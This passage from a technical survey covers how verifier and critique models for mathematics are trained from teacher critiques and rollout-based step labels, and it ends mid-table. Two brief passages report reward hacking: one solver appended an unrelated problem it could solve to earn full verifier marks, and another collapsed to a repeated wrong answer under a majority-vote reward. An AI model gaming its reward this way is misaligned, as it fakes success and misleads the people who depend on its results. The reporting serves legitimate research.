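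A weak teacher can also do harm. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) varied the model that wrote the critiques and kept the student fixed. The student here was a score-only verifier that read the critique along with the response, so the result concerns the quality of the text. A LLaMA-7B student had these accuracies on RewardBench's reasoning pairs:

| Who wrote the critiques | Accuracy |
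|---|---|
| Nobody | 54.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 43.1% |
| Command R | 58.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 66.8% |
| Command R+ | 69.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75.0% |

The student did worse with critiques from a model its own size than with no critiques. A larger student, with 35 billion parameters, was less easily misled, scoring 71.8% without critiques and 73.9% with critiques from LLaMA2-7B-Chat.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, took only the text from the teacher and used PRM800K's human step labels. They had noticed that models' critiques of mathematics tend to repeat the solution's own reasoning and then approve it. To get something better, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct work on one step at a time, in three passes:

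1. It critiqued the step, with the whole solution in view.
2. It then tried 16 times either to check the step by another method or to find fault with its first critique. The researchers picked at random one attempt whose verdict matched the human label.
3. It merged the two texts into one, written as if a single author had paused and thought again.

A solution entered the training set only if a second-pass verdict matched the human label at every step. This left about 4,500 critiques containing 27,806 step verdicts. At 18 calls to the teacher per step, these verdicts required at least 500,000 calls, not counting calls for discarded solutions.

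The second pass reversed a wrong first verdict on 14% of the flawed steps in the final set, and on 3% of the correct ones. These reversals give the student examples of a critic correcting itself. However, allowing 16 attempts makes the filter easier to pass by luck. If the teacher rejects a flawed step only one time in ten, and for no good reason, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts rejects it is $1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 81\%$. The filter would then keep a critique with the right verdict but an invented reason.

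The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, improved from an average F1 of 34.1 to 54.1 across the four parts of ProcessBench and two similar tests. Its teacher, which has ten times as many parameters, scored 54.6 when prompted directly. The student surpassed the teacher only after reinforcement learning on labels from other sources. It reached 63.5 with 14,200 solutions labelled from rollouts, and 67.1 with 40,700 human-labelled ones.

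Olympiad proofs usually have no answer key to filter against. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, trained Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra to write and check such proofs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote proofs for 15,879 hard problems. Apparently the same model then wrote verification traces, which gave each proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and meta-verification traces, which assessed whether those judgments were reliable. The filter removed unfinished and malformed texts and any verification without a readable score, but it did not compare the scores with an outside judgment. The researchers also discarded some of the verifications that gave a score of 0, so that incorrect proofs wouldn't dominate. The final set had 414,890 examples, of which 236,360 were verification traces, 52,016 were meta-verification traces, and the rest were proofs and revisions.

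The test of how the model had changed as a verifier used 300 proofs and took the scores of a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 as correct. A verifier counted as accepting a proof only if all eight of its judgments gave the proof full marks. The set leans towards difficult proofs with high scores, so the rates are useful only for comparing verifiers.

| Version of Nemotron 3 Ultra | False acceptance | False rejection |
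|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Trained on the teacher's traces | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Trained only to write proofs, by reinforcement learning | 12.4% | 64.2% |

Training on the traces made the model far stricter, so it rejected more flawed proofs but also more correct ones. The critiques are probably not the only cause, because the version trained only to write proofs also became stricter. A model that has become better at proofs may find more gaps in them. In Moshkov and colleagues' search, a false rejection does little harm because the proof stays in the pool for revision, while a false acceptance ends the search on a bad proof.

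### A teacher that sees the solution

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, used Qwen3-8B as both teacher and student. The only difference was that the teacher's prompt included a reference solution. Let $x$ be the problem, $y$ the attempted solution, $y^*$ the reference, and $z$ the verdict together with its critique. The loss is

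$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[D\big(V_\theta(z\mid x,y)\,\big\|\,V^{*}(z\mid x,y,y^{*})\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta).$$

Here $V_\theta$ is the student and $V^*$ is the teacher. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two assign the same probability to every text and grows as their probabilities become more different. The last term is the usual reward for a verdict that agrees with the final answer.

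The first term is computed on critiques that the student writes. After each word, the teacher is given the reference and the critique so far, and it outputs probabilities for the next word. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In ordinary offline imitation, the teacher writes the whole critique, so the student is trained only to continue the teacher's text.

In tests of the verifiers, Qwen3-8B wrote a solution, and the verifier either accepted it or sent it back with a critique for Qwen3-8B to revise it, for up to 20 rounds. The problems were either "Hard", meaning Qwen3-8B alone solved them in fewer than 20% of its attempts, or "Hardest", meaning it failed in all 32 attempts.

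With the new verifier, the loop ended with 27.4% of attempts correct on Hard and 5.5% on Hardest, up to twice the accuracy with an untrained verifier. The doubling must be on Hardest, because accuracy on Hard rose by only about a third, from 20.6%. Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, got 17.8% on Hard and 2.7% on Hardest without a verifier. Training the verifier with a reward for only its verdict helped slightly, but training it offline to imitate the teacher's critiques did not help.

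Wu and Raghunathan attribute the failure to a mismatch between training and use. Suppose the teacher, having seen the reference, opens its critique by claiming that step 4 is wrong, then explains why. A student trained offline learns to open with an equally confident claim. On a new problem it may wrongly blame step 2, and it has never practised continuing from a mistaken start. On-policy training (training on the student's own text) covers this case, because when the student blames step 2, the teacher assigns higher probability to words that retract the claim.

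Ankner and colleagues found a similar result with scores, but offline imitation worked for GenRM, ThinkPRM and DeepCritic's students. All three filtered the teacher's critiques against labels and measured how well the verifier judged solutions, whereas this experiment measured whether the critiques led to better solutions. Part of the earlier gains probably also came from learning a usable format. Wu and Raghunathan don't claim that on-policy training is better in general.

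One experiment tested whether training had improved the critiques or only the verdicts. It replaced every verdict with the true one and varied the accompanying text. On Hard problems, an untrained verifier's critiques raised final accuracy by 5.2 points over a bare notice that the solution seemed wrong. The trained verifier's critiques raised it by another 3.2 points.

The improved critiques can still be poor. In one printed example, the first 2,020 terms of a sequence are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every later term is the average of the 2,020 terms before it. The solution takes the limit to be the plain average of the first 2,020 terms, and answers 1,010. The trained verifier rejects this assumption, correctly, but explains only that repeated averaging leads to a different limit. A helpful critique would point out that later starting terms count for more. Weighting the $i$-th term by $i$ gives

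$$\frac{\sum i^2}{\sum i}=\frac{2\cdot 2020+1}{3}=1347,$$

which is the right answer. In another example, the trained verifier rejects a figure of 140 hours and then gives the correct time as 5 days and 20 hours, which is 140 hours.

This method tends to produce vague critiques. A teacher that has the reference can mark a solution wrong without finding the error. It may write that the answer should be 1,347, or that the right approach uses coordinates. Neither remark identifies a fault in the solution, and the second could also be made about a valid solution that uses another method. Four of the seven printed critiques from the trained verifier refer to "the correct approach" in this way.

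A student trained on critiques that compare a solution with a reference learns to make such comparisons without having the reference. On easy problems it can work out the missing answer, as GenRM seems to do when it fills in its "Expected Answer" lines. On problems it cannot solve, it has to guess what the reference would have contained, so the habit is least useful where the teacher most needed the reference. A developer can prompt the teacher to locate the error with the reference but explain it from the solution alone, and can drop critiques that mention the reference. Neither measure guarantees that the explanation is sound.

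### More computation on the same item

A model's judgments of one solution vary from one attempt to the next, and combining them can produce better data than any single attempt. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tested this without giving the teacher any known answers. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, and Qwen3-32B verified them step by step. They tried several ways of spending more effort on each verification:

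- In a step vote, the teacher writes 16 verifications and the majority decides each step. One verification that agrees with the majority at every step goes into the training set.
- An outcome vote works the same way but considers only the overall verdict.
- In critique-and-merge, the teacher looks for mistakes in its own verification and then writes a corrected version, much as in DeepCritic but without labels.

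Each method gave about 63,000 examples, which they used to train Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One version of the student wrote a critique before each step verdict, and the other gave only the verdicts. For comparison, they also made a set by showing the teacher the known final answer. The average F1 scores on ProcessBench were:

| How the teacher produced the data | Student gives verdicts only | Student writes critiques |
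|---|---|---|
| One verification | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Critique-and-merge | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Outcome vote | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Outcome vote, then critique-and-merge | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Step vote | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Known answer shown to the teacher | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Using the step vote scored 1.1 points higher than using the known answer for verdicts, and 2.5 points higher for critiques. The researchers think that seeing the known answer leads the teacher to judge steps by the outcome, so it accepts flawed steps when a solution's final answer is right and rejects sound steps when the final answer is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues saw similar behaviour in physics, where models given a false answer key faulted correct steps.

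The comparison gives voting an advantage, though. The voting methods used 16 verifications of each solution, while the known-answer method appears to have used one. The researchers did not combine voting with the known answer, or use the answer to filter the critiques afterwards. A bare final answer also helps much less than a worked solution. So the result shows that extra computation can make up for a missing answer key, but not that voting is better than a key used well.

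In every row, the student that wrote critiques scored 1.6 to 4.1 points lower than the one that gave only verdicts. But its verdicts were more useful as a reward for training a solver. A 7-billion-parameter solver trained on them averaged 41.1% on three competition benchmarks, against 34.0% with the other student's verdicts. On a wider set of six benchmarks, it reached 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for a solver rewarded by checking its final answers against the correct ones.

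These results required strict rules on the format of solutions. Without them, the solver learned to end its answer with an unrelated problem that it could solve. The verifier judged the added problem and gave full marks, while the solver's accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero.

### What the student inherits

A student copies the teacher's habits along with its judgments. Ankner and colleagues asked their teacher to consider whether a response was helpful, relevant and concise, and what information it lacked. Their student never saw these instructions, but it covers all four points even when it judges algebra. One question asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal:

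$$x=\frac{2}{x}-1 \;\Rightarrow\; x^2+x-2=0 \;\Rightarrow\; x=1 \text{ or } x=-2,$$

so the answer is −2. A flawed response gets a sign wrong and answers −1. The 8-billion-parameter student complains that this response doesn't explain the quadratic formula to beginners, and then endorses −1 as the only valid solution. (Substituting −1 into the right-hand side gives −3.) It still scores the response below a correct one, so RewardBench counts the judgment as a success.

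DeepCritic's student models learned to write second checks that can merely repeat the first, and filtering critiques by their verdicts can't detect this. In an example that Yang and colleagues print in full, their best verifier checks a solution that seeks the remainder of $2^8$ on division by 5. It confirms four small remainders, writes that it will look at them from a different perspective, and repeats the same four divisions. It then approves a step claiming that the remainders of $2^n$ and $2^{n+1}$ multiply to give the remainder of $2^{n+2}$. This claim fails at $n=0$, where the product is 2 but the remainder of $2^2$ is 4.

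When the teacher model also supplies the labels, the verifier easily learns the teacher's leniency, such as a habit of overlooking small gaps in proofs. A format check doesn't catch this, and neither does a vote among the teacher's own judgments.

Voting removes only the mistakes that vary between attempts. Rahman and colleagues marked 788 steps by hand and found that a single verification agreed with them on 76%. If each attempt had an independent 76% chance of being right on every step, a majority of 16 would be right about 99% of the time. The step vote agreed with the human marks on only 89%. The human marking may explain some of the gap, but most of it presumably comes from steps that the teacher misjudges on most attempts. The vote gives these steps confident but wrong labels, and the student is trained on them as if they were correct.

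Related models also share mistakes. In the Nemotron test, the version trained on the teacher's traces accepted eight incorrect proofs. The original version accepts 31.6% of incorrect proofs, so it would have accepted two or three of those eight if its mistakes were independent of the trained version's, but it accepted six. Some proofs would probably fool any reader, so shared training may not explain all of the overlap. One accepted proof relied on a false claim of symmetry, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion. Each of the three versions judged that proof eight times and gave it full marks every time.

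Changing the teacher may not remove such blind spots. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the Nemotron system's own verifiers and the outside jury, which used models from three other companies, each estimated the system's score at about 32 points. The official graders gave it 30. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the whole difference to two problems, on which both sets of models gave too much credit to proofs that officially earned one point each.

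Using several teachers should still help with mistakes that only one of them makes. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback*, argue that critiques from a single model such as GPT-4 often contain flaws. They collected critiques from several models and used a further round of critique to combine the good parts. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on the result performed nearly as well as models ten times its size.

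### Without a stronger teacher

The developer of a leading model has no better model to copy, but can give its own model an advantage when generating the training data, such as 16 attempts or a reference solution. A student trained on the resulting critiques then learns to write similar ones in one attempt, without the reference solution.

Rahman and colleagues tested this by replacing their 32-billion-parameter teacher with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which also wrote the solutions and served as the student. With prompting alone, this model has an F1 of 52.2 on ProcessBench. Training it on its own single verifications raised the F1 to 61.8, and training it on its own step votes raised it to 65.1. The second score is 2.4 points below the result with the larger teacher and 1.3 points below the result when that teacher was given the known answers.

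A reference solution can reveal mistakes the model makes every time, which voting cannot do. Wu and Raghunathan's results on problems their model never solved depend on this. They also obtained large gains on science questions. In the hardest bin, where the model almost never succeeded, the loop's accuracy rose from 2.1% with an untrained verifier to 21.0%. But the training problems must already have been solved, so the method can't directly make data from open questions.

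Agreement is then the main signal left, and it is safer to use for building a fixed dataset than as a reward during training. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded a solver for matching the majority answer among its own 16 solutions, it at first kept pace with a solver trained on true answers. After about 150 steps its accuracy collapsed, because it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

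## Estimating whether a step is correct from rollouts

A verifier that must find the first wrong step in a solution needs labels for individual steps, but an answer key only labels whole solutions, and paying people to label steps is expensive. Rollouts can be used to estimate step labels from the answer key alone. If a language model continues from the first four steps of a solution and reaches the right answer in at least one attempt, those four steps are probably correct. If every attempt fails, at least one of the four is probably wrong.

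### The procedure

Researchers call this Monte Carlo estimation, the general name for estimating a probability by repeated random trials. It runs as follows.

1. A model writes solutions to problems with known answers, and a program cuts each solution into steps, usually at line breaks.
2. After each step, a completion model reads the problem and the solution so far and writes $K$ rollouts, each continuing to a final answer.
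3. An answer checker counts how many of the $K$ rollouts reach the known answer. Call this count $c$.
4. The count becomes a hard label or a soft label:

$$y_{\text{hard}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\ge 1,\\ 0 & \text{if } c=0,\end{cases}\qquad\qquad y_{\text{soft}}=\frac{c}{K}.$$

5. The developer usually drops every step after the first one with no successes, just as ProcessBench stops at the first error.

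Suppose $K=8$ and the rollouts from each of the first four steps succeed 7, 5, 2 and 0 times, respectively. The soft labels are 0.875, 0.625, 0.25 and 0. The hard labels are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so step 4 counts as the first error.

A score-only verifier trains on these labels directly. For a critique-writing verifier, the developer can use them in place of human step labels in a filter like ThinkPRM's, keeping the critiques that approve steps 1 to 3 and reject step 4. The labels can also be the reward in reinforcement learning, as they were for one version of DeepCritic. Nearly all the experiments in this section trained score-only verifiers, so they are evidence about the labels and only indirectly about critiques selected with them.

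Generating the rollouts takes most of the compute. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCAN* that a ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step needs 80 rollouts.

### Math-Shepherd and the search for the first error

Most later work copies the version in *Math-Shepherd* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), who defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They used LLemma-7B, a small mathematics model, to generate eight rollouts per step for about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. Even at five steps per solution, that makes 17.6 million rollouts. They still expected this to cost far less than human annotation.

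The resulting score-only verifier chose among 256 solutions per problem from a 67-billion-parameter model. Its choices were correct on 93.3% of GSM8K problems, compared with 92.6% for a verifier trained on final-answer labels and 88.2% for a majority vote. On 500 MATH problems, its choices were correct 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% for the final-answer verifier and 45.4% for the majority vote.

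To check the labels, Wang, Li and colleagues labeled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels matched the manual labels 86% of the time when LLaMA2-70B wrote four rollouts per step. The actual dataset came from the much smaller LLemma-7B, so its labels may be worse. With more than four rollouts, soft labels kept getting closer to the manual labels, but hard labels became less accurate. The researchers attributed the drop to wrong steps from which some rollout still reached the correct answer.

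Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduce the computation by looking only for the first error. Their method, OmegaPRM, uses binary search on solutions with wrong answers. The completion model continues from the middle of the solution. If any rollout reaches the correct answer, the first half counts as correct and the search moves to the second half. If none does, the first error should be in the first half. The search keeps halving the remaining steps until one is left.

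In the paper's illustration, a quarter of the rollouts succeed after step 4, half succeed after step 6, and none succeed after step 7, so step 7 is the first error. With eight rollouts per tested step, this binary search takes 24 rollouts, whereas testing all eight steps takes 64. In general, with $K$ rollouts per tested step, a solution of $M$ steps needs about $K\log_2 M$ rollouts instead of $KM$.

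OmegaPRM also reuses its rollouts. A rollout that fails from a promising partial solution must contain a new mistake, so the method searches that rollout next. It prefers failures from partial solutions that usually succeed, since the model should have been able to avoid those mistakes. With the same amount of compute, Luo and colleagues got 15 million labels, against 200,000 from testing every step. They cut solutions into about 16 pieces, so halving alone reduces the number of tests by a factor of four. Most of the 75-fold gain therefore presumably comes from the reuse.

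The verifier trained on a tenth of these labels helped a little. Weighting a vote among 64 Gemini Pro solutions by the verifier's scores raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 67.2% to 69.4%. Most of the paper's headline improvement, from 51% to 69.4%, came from the voting itself.

Binary search relies on every test being right, which Luo and colleagues say they assume. If the first error is at step 3 of 16 and a lucky rollout succeeds from step 8, the search moves to the second half and can never return to step 3. To reduce such mistakes, they removed questions that were too easy or too hard for the model.

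Using fewer rollouts doesn't necessarily save time. Ding and colleagues found tree search inefficient at scale because each test has to wait for the result of the previous one, so it is hard to run many at once. They went back to testing steps in order and stopping at the first one with no successful rollouts. They used small models and labelled steps only in solutions with wrong answers, and made 197,000 training examples in 374.5 GPU hours, or about seven seconds of GPU time each.

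### Success is not correctness

What the count estimates is

$$q_t=\Pr(\text{right final answer}\mid\text{problem, first } t \text{ steps, completion model}).$$

An estimate from rollouts can be wrong about step $t$ in either direction. The completion model may correct a wrong step or reach the right answer despite it. It may also start from correct steps and fail because the rest of the problem is too hard for it.

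Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, show both errors in the scores of a verifier trained on rollout labels. One problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution correctly reaches $10101 = 3\times 7\times 481$ and then treats 481 as prime, although $481 = 13\times 37$. The verifier gave that step 88.9 out of 100. A completion model can easily recover here by factoring 481 itself, so steps like this one often get the label "correct". In the other problem, the solution converts 212 in base 3 to 23, which is right, and the verifier gave the step 40.3. (The working as printed has a 1 where it should have a 2, which may have lowered the score.)

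Sampling more rollouts doesn't solve the problem. If a single rollout succeeds with probability $r$, the chance that at least one of $K$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-r)^K.$$

Take a wrong step from which the completion model recovers 10% of the time, and a correct step in a hard problem from which it succeeds 5% of the time. Under the rule that any success makes a step correct, the labels go wrong this often:

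| Rollouts per step ($K$) | Wrong step gets the label "correct" | Correct step gets the label "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% |
| 4 | 34% | 81% |
| 8 | 57% | 66% |
| 16 | 81% | 44% |
| 32 | 97% | 19% |
| 128 | over 99.99% | 0.1% |

At $K=8$, a common choice, both labels are wrong more often than not. At $K=128$, the second error is very rare, but the first is almost certain. Wang, Li and colleagues saw the same effect when extra rollouts made their hard labels less accurate.

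A stricter rule that requires two successes out of eight passes the wrong step only 19% of the time, but it rejects the correct one 94% of the time. Soft labels don't help with this pair, since with enough rollouts they converge to 0.10 for the wrong step and 0.05 for the correct one. The wrong step has the better chance of success, so no threshold on the number of successes can make the correct step pass more often than the wrong one.

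Both errors are harmful when the labels are used to select critiques, because the filter keeps critiques that missed a real error or reported one that doesn't exist. Wrong final-answer labels cause the same problem. A critique-writing verifier learns a paragraph of false argument from a mislabeled step, whereas a score-only verifier would learn only one wrong score.

Rollouts work especially poorly on solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step. The solution itself gets from the faulty step to the right answer, so a rollout from that step can also reach it, and with enough rollouts the step will get the label "correct".

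### Thresholds, and hard against soft labels

Given these errors, it isn't obvious how many rollouts should have to succeed for a step to be labeled correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on the Qwen team tested thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 on 3 million training examples, with eight rollouts per step. Verifiers performed worse as the threshold rose, both in choosing the best of eight solutions and on ProcessBench. The team recommends labeling a step correct if at least one rollout succeeds.

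Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, found the same with problems that include images. Their dataset has 565,000 solutions with 16 rollouts per step. They trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as score-only verifiers and tested them against human step labels, measuring an overall F1 (the usual kind, calculated over steps):

| Label | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
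|---|---|---|
| Correct if at least 1 of 16 succeeds | 65.12 | 65.57 |
| Correct if at least 2 succeed | 64.26 | 65.27 |
| Correct if at least 3 succeed | 63.02 | 62.72 |
| Soft label | 61.54 | 62.23 |

Their explanation is that steps with few successes include both errors and hard but correct steps, and a stricter rule marks the correct ones as wrong. The balance of the data probably matters too, since only 3.57% of the steps in this dataset had no successes. Suppose 950 of 1,000 steps are correct. A stricter rule that newly mislabels 5% of them adds about 48 label errors, which would cancel out nearly all the benefit even if the rule caught all 50 wrong steps.

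These errors also accumulate over a solution, because a single correct step labeled "wrong" is enough to create a false first error. If each step of a correct ten-step solution has an independent 5% chance of being labeled "wrong", about 40% of such solutions ($1-0.95^{10}$) will appear to contain an error.

The evidence on soft labels is less consistent. Luo and colleagues got 70.1% accuracy in classifying steps with soft labels and 63.3% with hard labels, though on a small test set. Wang, Li and colleagues saw no substantial difference. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at first saw none either, as their verifiers trained on soft and hard labels both averaged an F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench. But when they kept only the examples on which a language model judge agreed with the rollouts about where the error was, hard labels did clearly better. They suggest that label noise had been hiding the difference.

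They give two reasons for preferring hard labels. A fully correct step often gets a soft label well below 1, which teaches the verifier to be unsure about sound work. Eight rollouts also give only a rough estimate. If the true chance of success is 50%, the standard error of $c/8$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{8}}\approx 0.18,$$

so soft labels of 0.25 and 0.75 are both unremarkable results for the same step. A hard label ignores most of this variation, since a step with a 50% chance of success gets no successes in eight tries only 0.4% of the time.

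The lenient rule therefore seems a sensible default for a verifier that judges steps. It is the best of the simple rules, though its labels may still be poor.

### How the labels depend on the completion model

Ding and colleagues measured how often using rollouts to locate the first error in a solution gives the wrong result, including missed errors and errors that don't exist. With eight rollouts per step on the solutions in ProcessBench, the result was wrong for 51.8% of solutions when Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was the completion model and 56.2% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

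They also had each completion model attempt every question 16 times from scratch, to see how the labeling mistakes varied with its ability. Rollouts placed the error too early mostly on questions the model rarely solved, where it failed even when the steps so far were right. The Qwen model's rollouts placed the error too late mostly on questions it usually solved, because it could recover from an early mistake and failed only after several. For the weaker Llama model, late placements were spread more evenly. On questions that a model usually solved, the label was often only a step or two late.

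So the same solution can get different labels from different completion models. Ding and colleagues conclude that labels are best when the model's ability suits the problem's difficulty. An excellent model gets an easy problem right whatever steps it starts from, and a poor model always fails on an olympiad problem, so in both cases the count carries almost no information about the steps.

So a larger completion model may not help. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven Qwen2.5 models with the human labels on a test portion of PRM800K. Accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%. The base mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 65.5%, while the general-purpose instruction model with 32 billion reached 63.1%. Among the general models, going from 7 to 14 billion parameters made no difference, and going to 32 billion added about two points.

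Wang, Li and colleagues found that larger completion models gave better labels, using 2023 models on grade-school problems. The stronger models probably helped mainly by failing less often from correct steps. Once a model seldom fails from correct steps, further ability mostly lets it recover from more errors. An ideal completion model would always solve the problem from a correct step and never from an incorrect one. Ordinary training doesn't produce such a model, because noticing mistakes is part of being good at mathematics.

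Wang, Li and colleagues also found that a completion model's labels became markedly worse when they removed the questions for the 160 test steps from its training data. They concluded that a completion model should learn the questions in advance.

### Steps that almost never succeed

A hard label treats a step with one success in 16 the same as a step with 16. Li and colleagues argue that the first kind often behaves like a wrong step with its label flipped. To see what flipping does, suppose a step is correct with probability $q$ and its label flips with probability $\eta$. The chance of seeing the label "correct" is then

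$$(1-2\eta)\,q+\eta.$$

With no flipping, this value is 1 for a step that is certainly correct and 0 for one that is certainly wrong. At $\eta=0.25$ the values are 0.75 and 0.25. At $\eta=0.5$ they are equal, so the label carries no information, and above 0.5 the value is higher for the wrong step than for the correct one.

To estimate how unreliable a positive label is, Li and colleagues treat the true success rate $r$ as unknown and calculate the probability that it is below some minimum, given the number of successful rollouts. If the minimum is 20% and every value of $r$ is equally likely before sampling, the probability that $r$ is below the minimum is 88% after one success in 16 rollouts, 24% after four, and 0.3% after eight.

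In the model, a step is unreliable if rollouts from it seldom succeed, so a correct step can also be unreliable if it is hard. The threshold experiments suggest there are many such steps, because relabelling the low-count steps as wrong made the verifiers worse.

The alternative is to leave doubtful solutions out. Li and colleagues compared subsets that each held a quarter of their data:

- A random quarter gave an F1 of 63.37.
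- The quarter with the lowest success rates gave 64.18. It had over three times the share of steps with no successes, so the verifier saw more errors, but many of its positive labels rested on one or two lucky rollouts.
- A quarter that favoured solutions with both correct and incorrect steps gave 64.70. It had nearly as many errors as the low-success quarter, and its positive steps were more reliable.
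- A quarter chosen for both a mixture of labels and high success rates on the positive steps gave 65.46, slightly above the 65.12 from training on everything.

The differences are small. But the last subset matched the full dataset with a quarter of the solutions, and another subset did equally well with a tenth. Much of the original data therefore added little.

### Correctness or progress as the target

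So far, this section has treated the success rate as a poor substitute for correctness. Xie and colleagues argue for this view most directly, saying that whether a step is correct depends on the step and what came before it, and should not change with the choice of completion model. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues similarly distinguish a verifier, which judges the current step, from a value model, which predicts whether the solution will succeed. Training a verifier on rollouts teaches it to predict success, as a value model does, instead of judging the step.

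Their results suggest that verifiers trained on rollout labels learn to predict whether the final answer will be correct. One can rank whole solutions by the product of their step scores, the lowest score, or the last score. The product and the lowest score make sense if each score is the chance that one step is correct. But for verifiers trained on rollout labels, the last score worked best, as one would expect if every score is already a forecast of whether the final answer will be correct. It worked worst for verifiers trained on labels from people or from a language model judge.

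Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, take the opposite position. Their aim is to find right answers, by search or by training a solver, and they doubt that rewarding correct steps is the best way to do it. A solver may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer. They propose to reward progress, which is the change in the chance of success:

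$$A_t = q_t - q_{t-1}.$$

The difference between success rate and progress matters when a search can keep only a few partial solutions. Suppose one step takes a promising solution from a 60% chance of success to 55%, and another takes a poor one from 30% to 50%. Ranking by success rate puts the first step higher, although it lowered the chance of success. The steps' progress scores are −0.05 and +0.20. Setlur and colleagues add progress to the usual measure of success, since a solution with a good chance is still worth keeping.

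They estimate progress with a completion model that differs from the solver, and here too the strongest model isn't the best choice. A very capable model succeeds whether it starts from before or after almost any step, and a very weak one always fails, so both give progress estimates close to zero. Useful models succeed after some of the solver's steps and fail after others, and they can be weaker than the solver.

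Score-only verifiers did well at this task when trained to predict progress, even though progress labels don't indicate whether a step is correct. Searching with these verifiers was more than 8% more accurate than generating complete solutions and ranking them with a verifier trained on final answers, and it used 1.5 to 5 times less computation. Using progress as a reward when training solvers raised accuracy by more than 6% over rewarding final answers alone, and it needed about a fifth to a sixth as many samples.

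If the chance of success is the target, what remains is the sampling noise. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, a later paper from the group behind the multimodal experiments, deal with it by training on the count itself. Their verifier outputs an estimate $\mu$ of the success rate and a number $\kappa$ that grows with its confidence. With $\alpha=\mu\kappa$ and $\beta=(1-\mu)\kappa$, the probability it assigns to $c$ successes in $K$ rollouts is

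$$p(c\mid K)=\binom{K}{c}\frac{B(c+\alpha,\;K-c+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. Training raises the probability of the counts that actually occurred. A soft label of 0.5 tells an ordinary verifier that the answer is exactly 0.5. Here, eight successes in 16 are also quite compatible with a true rate of 0.4 or 0.6, and the verifier pays only a small penalty for estimating either.

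With four different base models, this verifier chose better among 16 solutions than one trained on soft labels, by 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points on average. Part of the gain may come from the selection rule, which also penalized solutions with many uncertain steps. Although the verifier forecast success better, it was about as good at finding wrong steps as the one trained on soft labels.

An estimate of the chance of success may be all a search procedure needs, but a critique has to state what is wrong with a step, and a drop in that chance doesn't show what is wrong. A step that only restates the question makes no progress, yet it contains no mistake for a critique to report. If the solver chooses a valid but laborious method, a weak completion model will fail more often from there, and a critic trained to match that drop would have to find fault with correct mathematics.

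## Correcting rollout labels before critiques are trained on them

Rollouts give each step a number but no reasons, so a language model has to write the reasons. In consensus filtering, the developer keeps a critique only if its step verdicts agree with the rollout labels. Khalifa and colleagues did much the same for ThinkPRM, but with human labels. Neither the rollout labels nor the model's verdicts are reliable, but developers hope the two are wrong on different solutions, which would make their agreement better evidence than either alone.

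### GenPRM

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the recipe. Its verifier, which is unrelated to GenRM despite the similar name, goes through a solution step by step, writing an analysis and a short Python program before giving its verdict on each step.

1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote solutions to the 7,500 training problems of MATH. Each response began with "Step 1:", so the model numbered its own steps. For very easy and very hard problems the researchers sampled up to 2,048 solutions, and they dropped a problem if these were all right or all wrong.
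2. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote $K$ rollouts from each step. $K$ was 128 for problems with a success rate below 10%, 64 for rates from 10% to 90%, and 32 above that.
3. The researchers labelled each step by comparing the success rates after and before it.
4. QwQ-32B critiqued each solution. For every step it wrote an analysis and some code, a program ran the code, and the model continued with the output in view. It ended by naming the first wrong step or reporting none.
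5. If QwQ-32B's verdicts differed from the labels on even one step, the researchers discarded the whole solution. This removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples.
6. Reasoning models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series, trained on the surviving critiques by next-token prediction.

The rollouts take a lot of compute. At eight steps per solution and $K=64$, the roughly 47,000 solutions that entered the filter would need about 24 million rollouts.

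The label in step 3 comes from a ratio. Let $\hat q_t$ be the share of rollouts that succeed after step $t$, and $\hat q_0$ the share of complete solutions to the problem that are right. Then

$$P_t=\frac{\hat q_t}{\hat q_{t-1}},$$

and a step counts as correct if $P_t\ge 0.8$. Here is an invented solution to a problem that the model solves half the time, with 64 rollouts per step:

| Step | Successes out of 64 | Hard label | Ratio | Label from the ratio |
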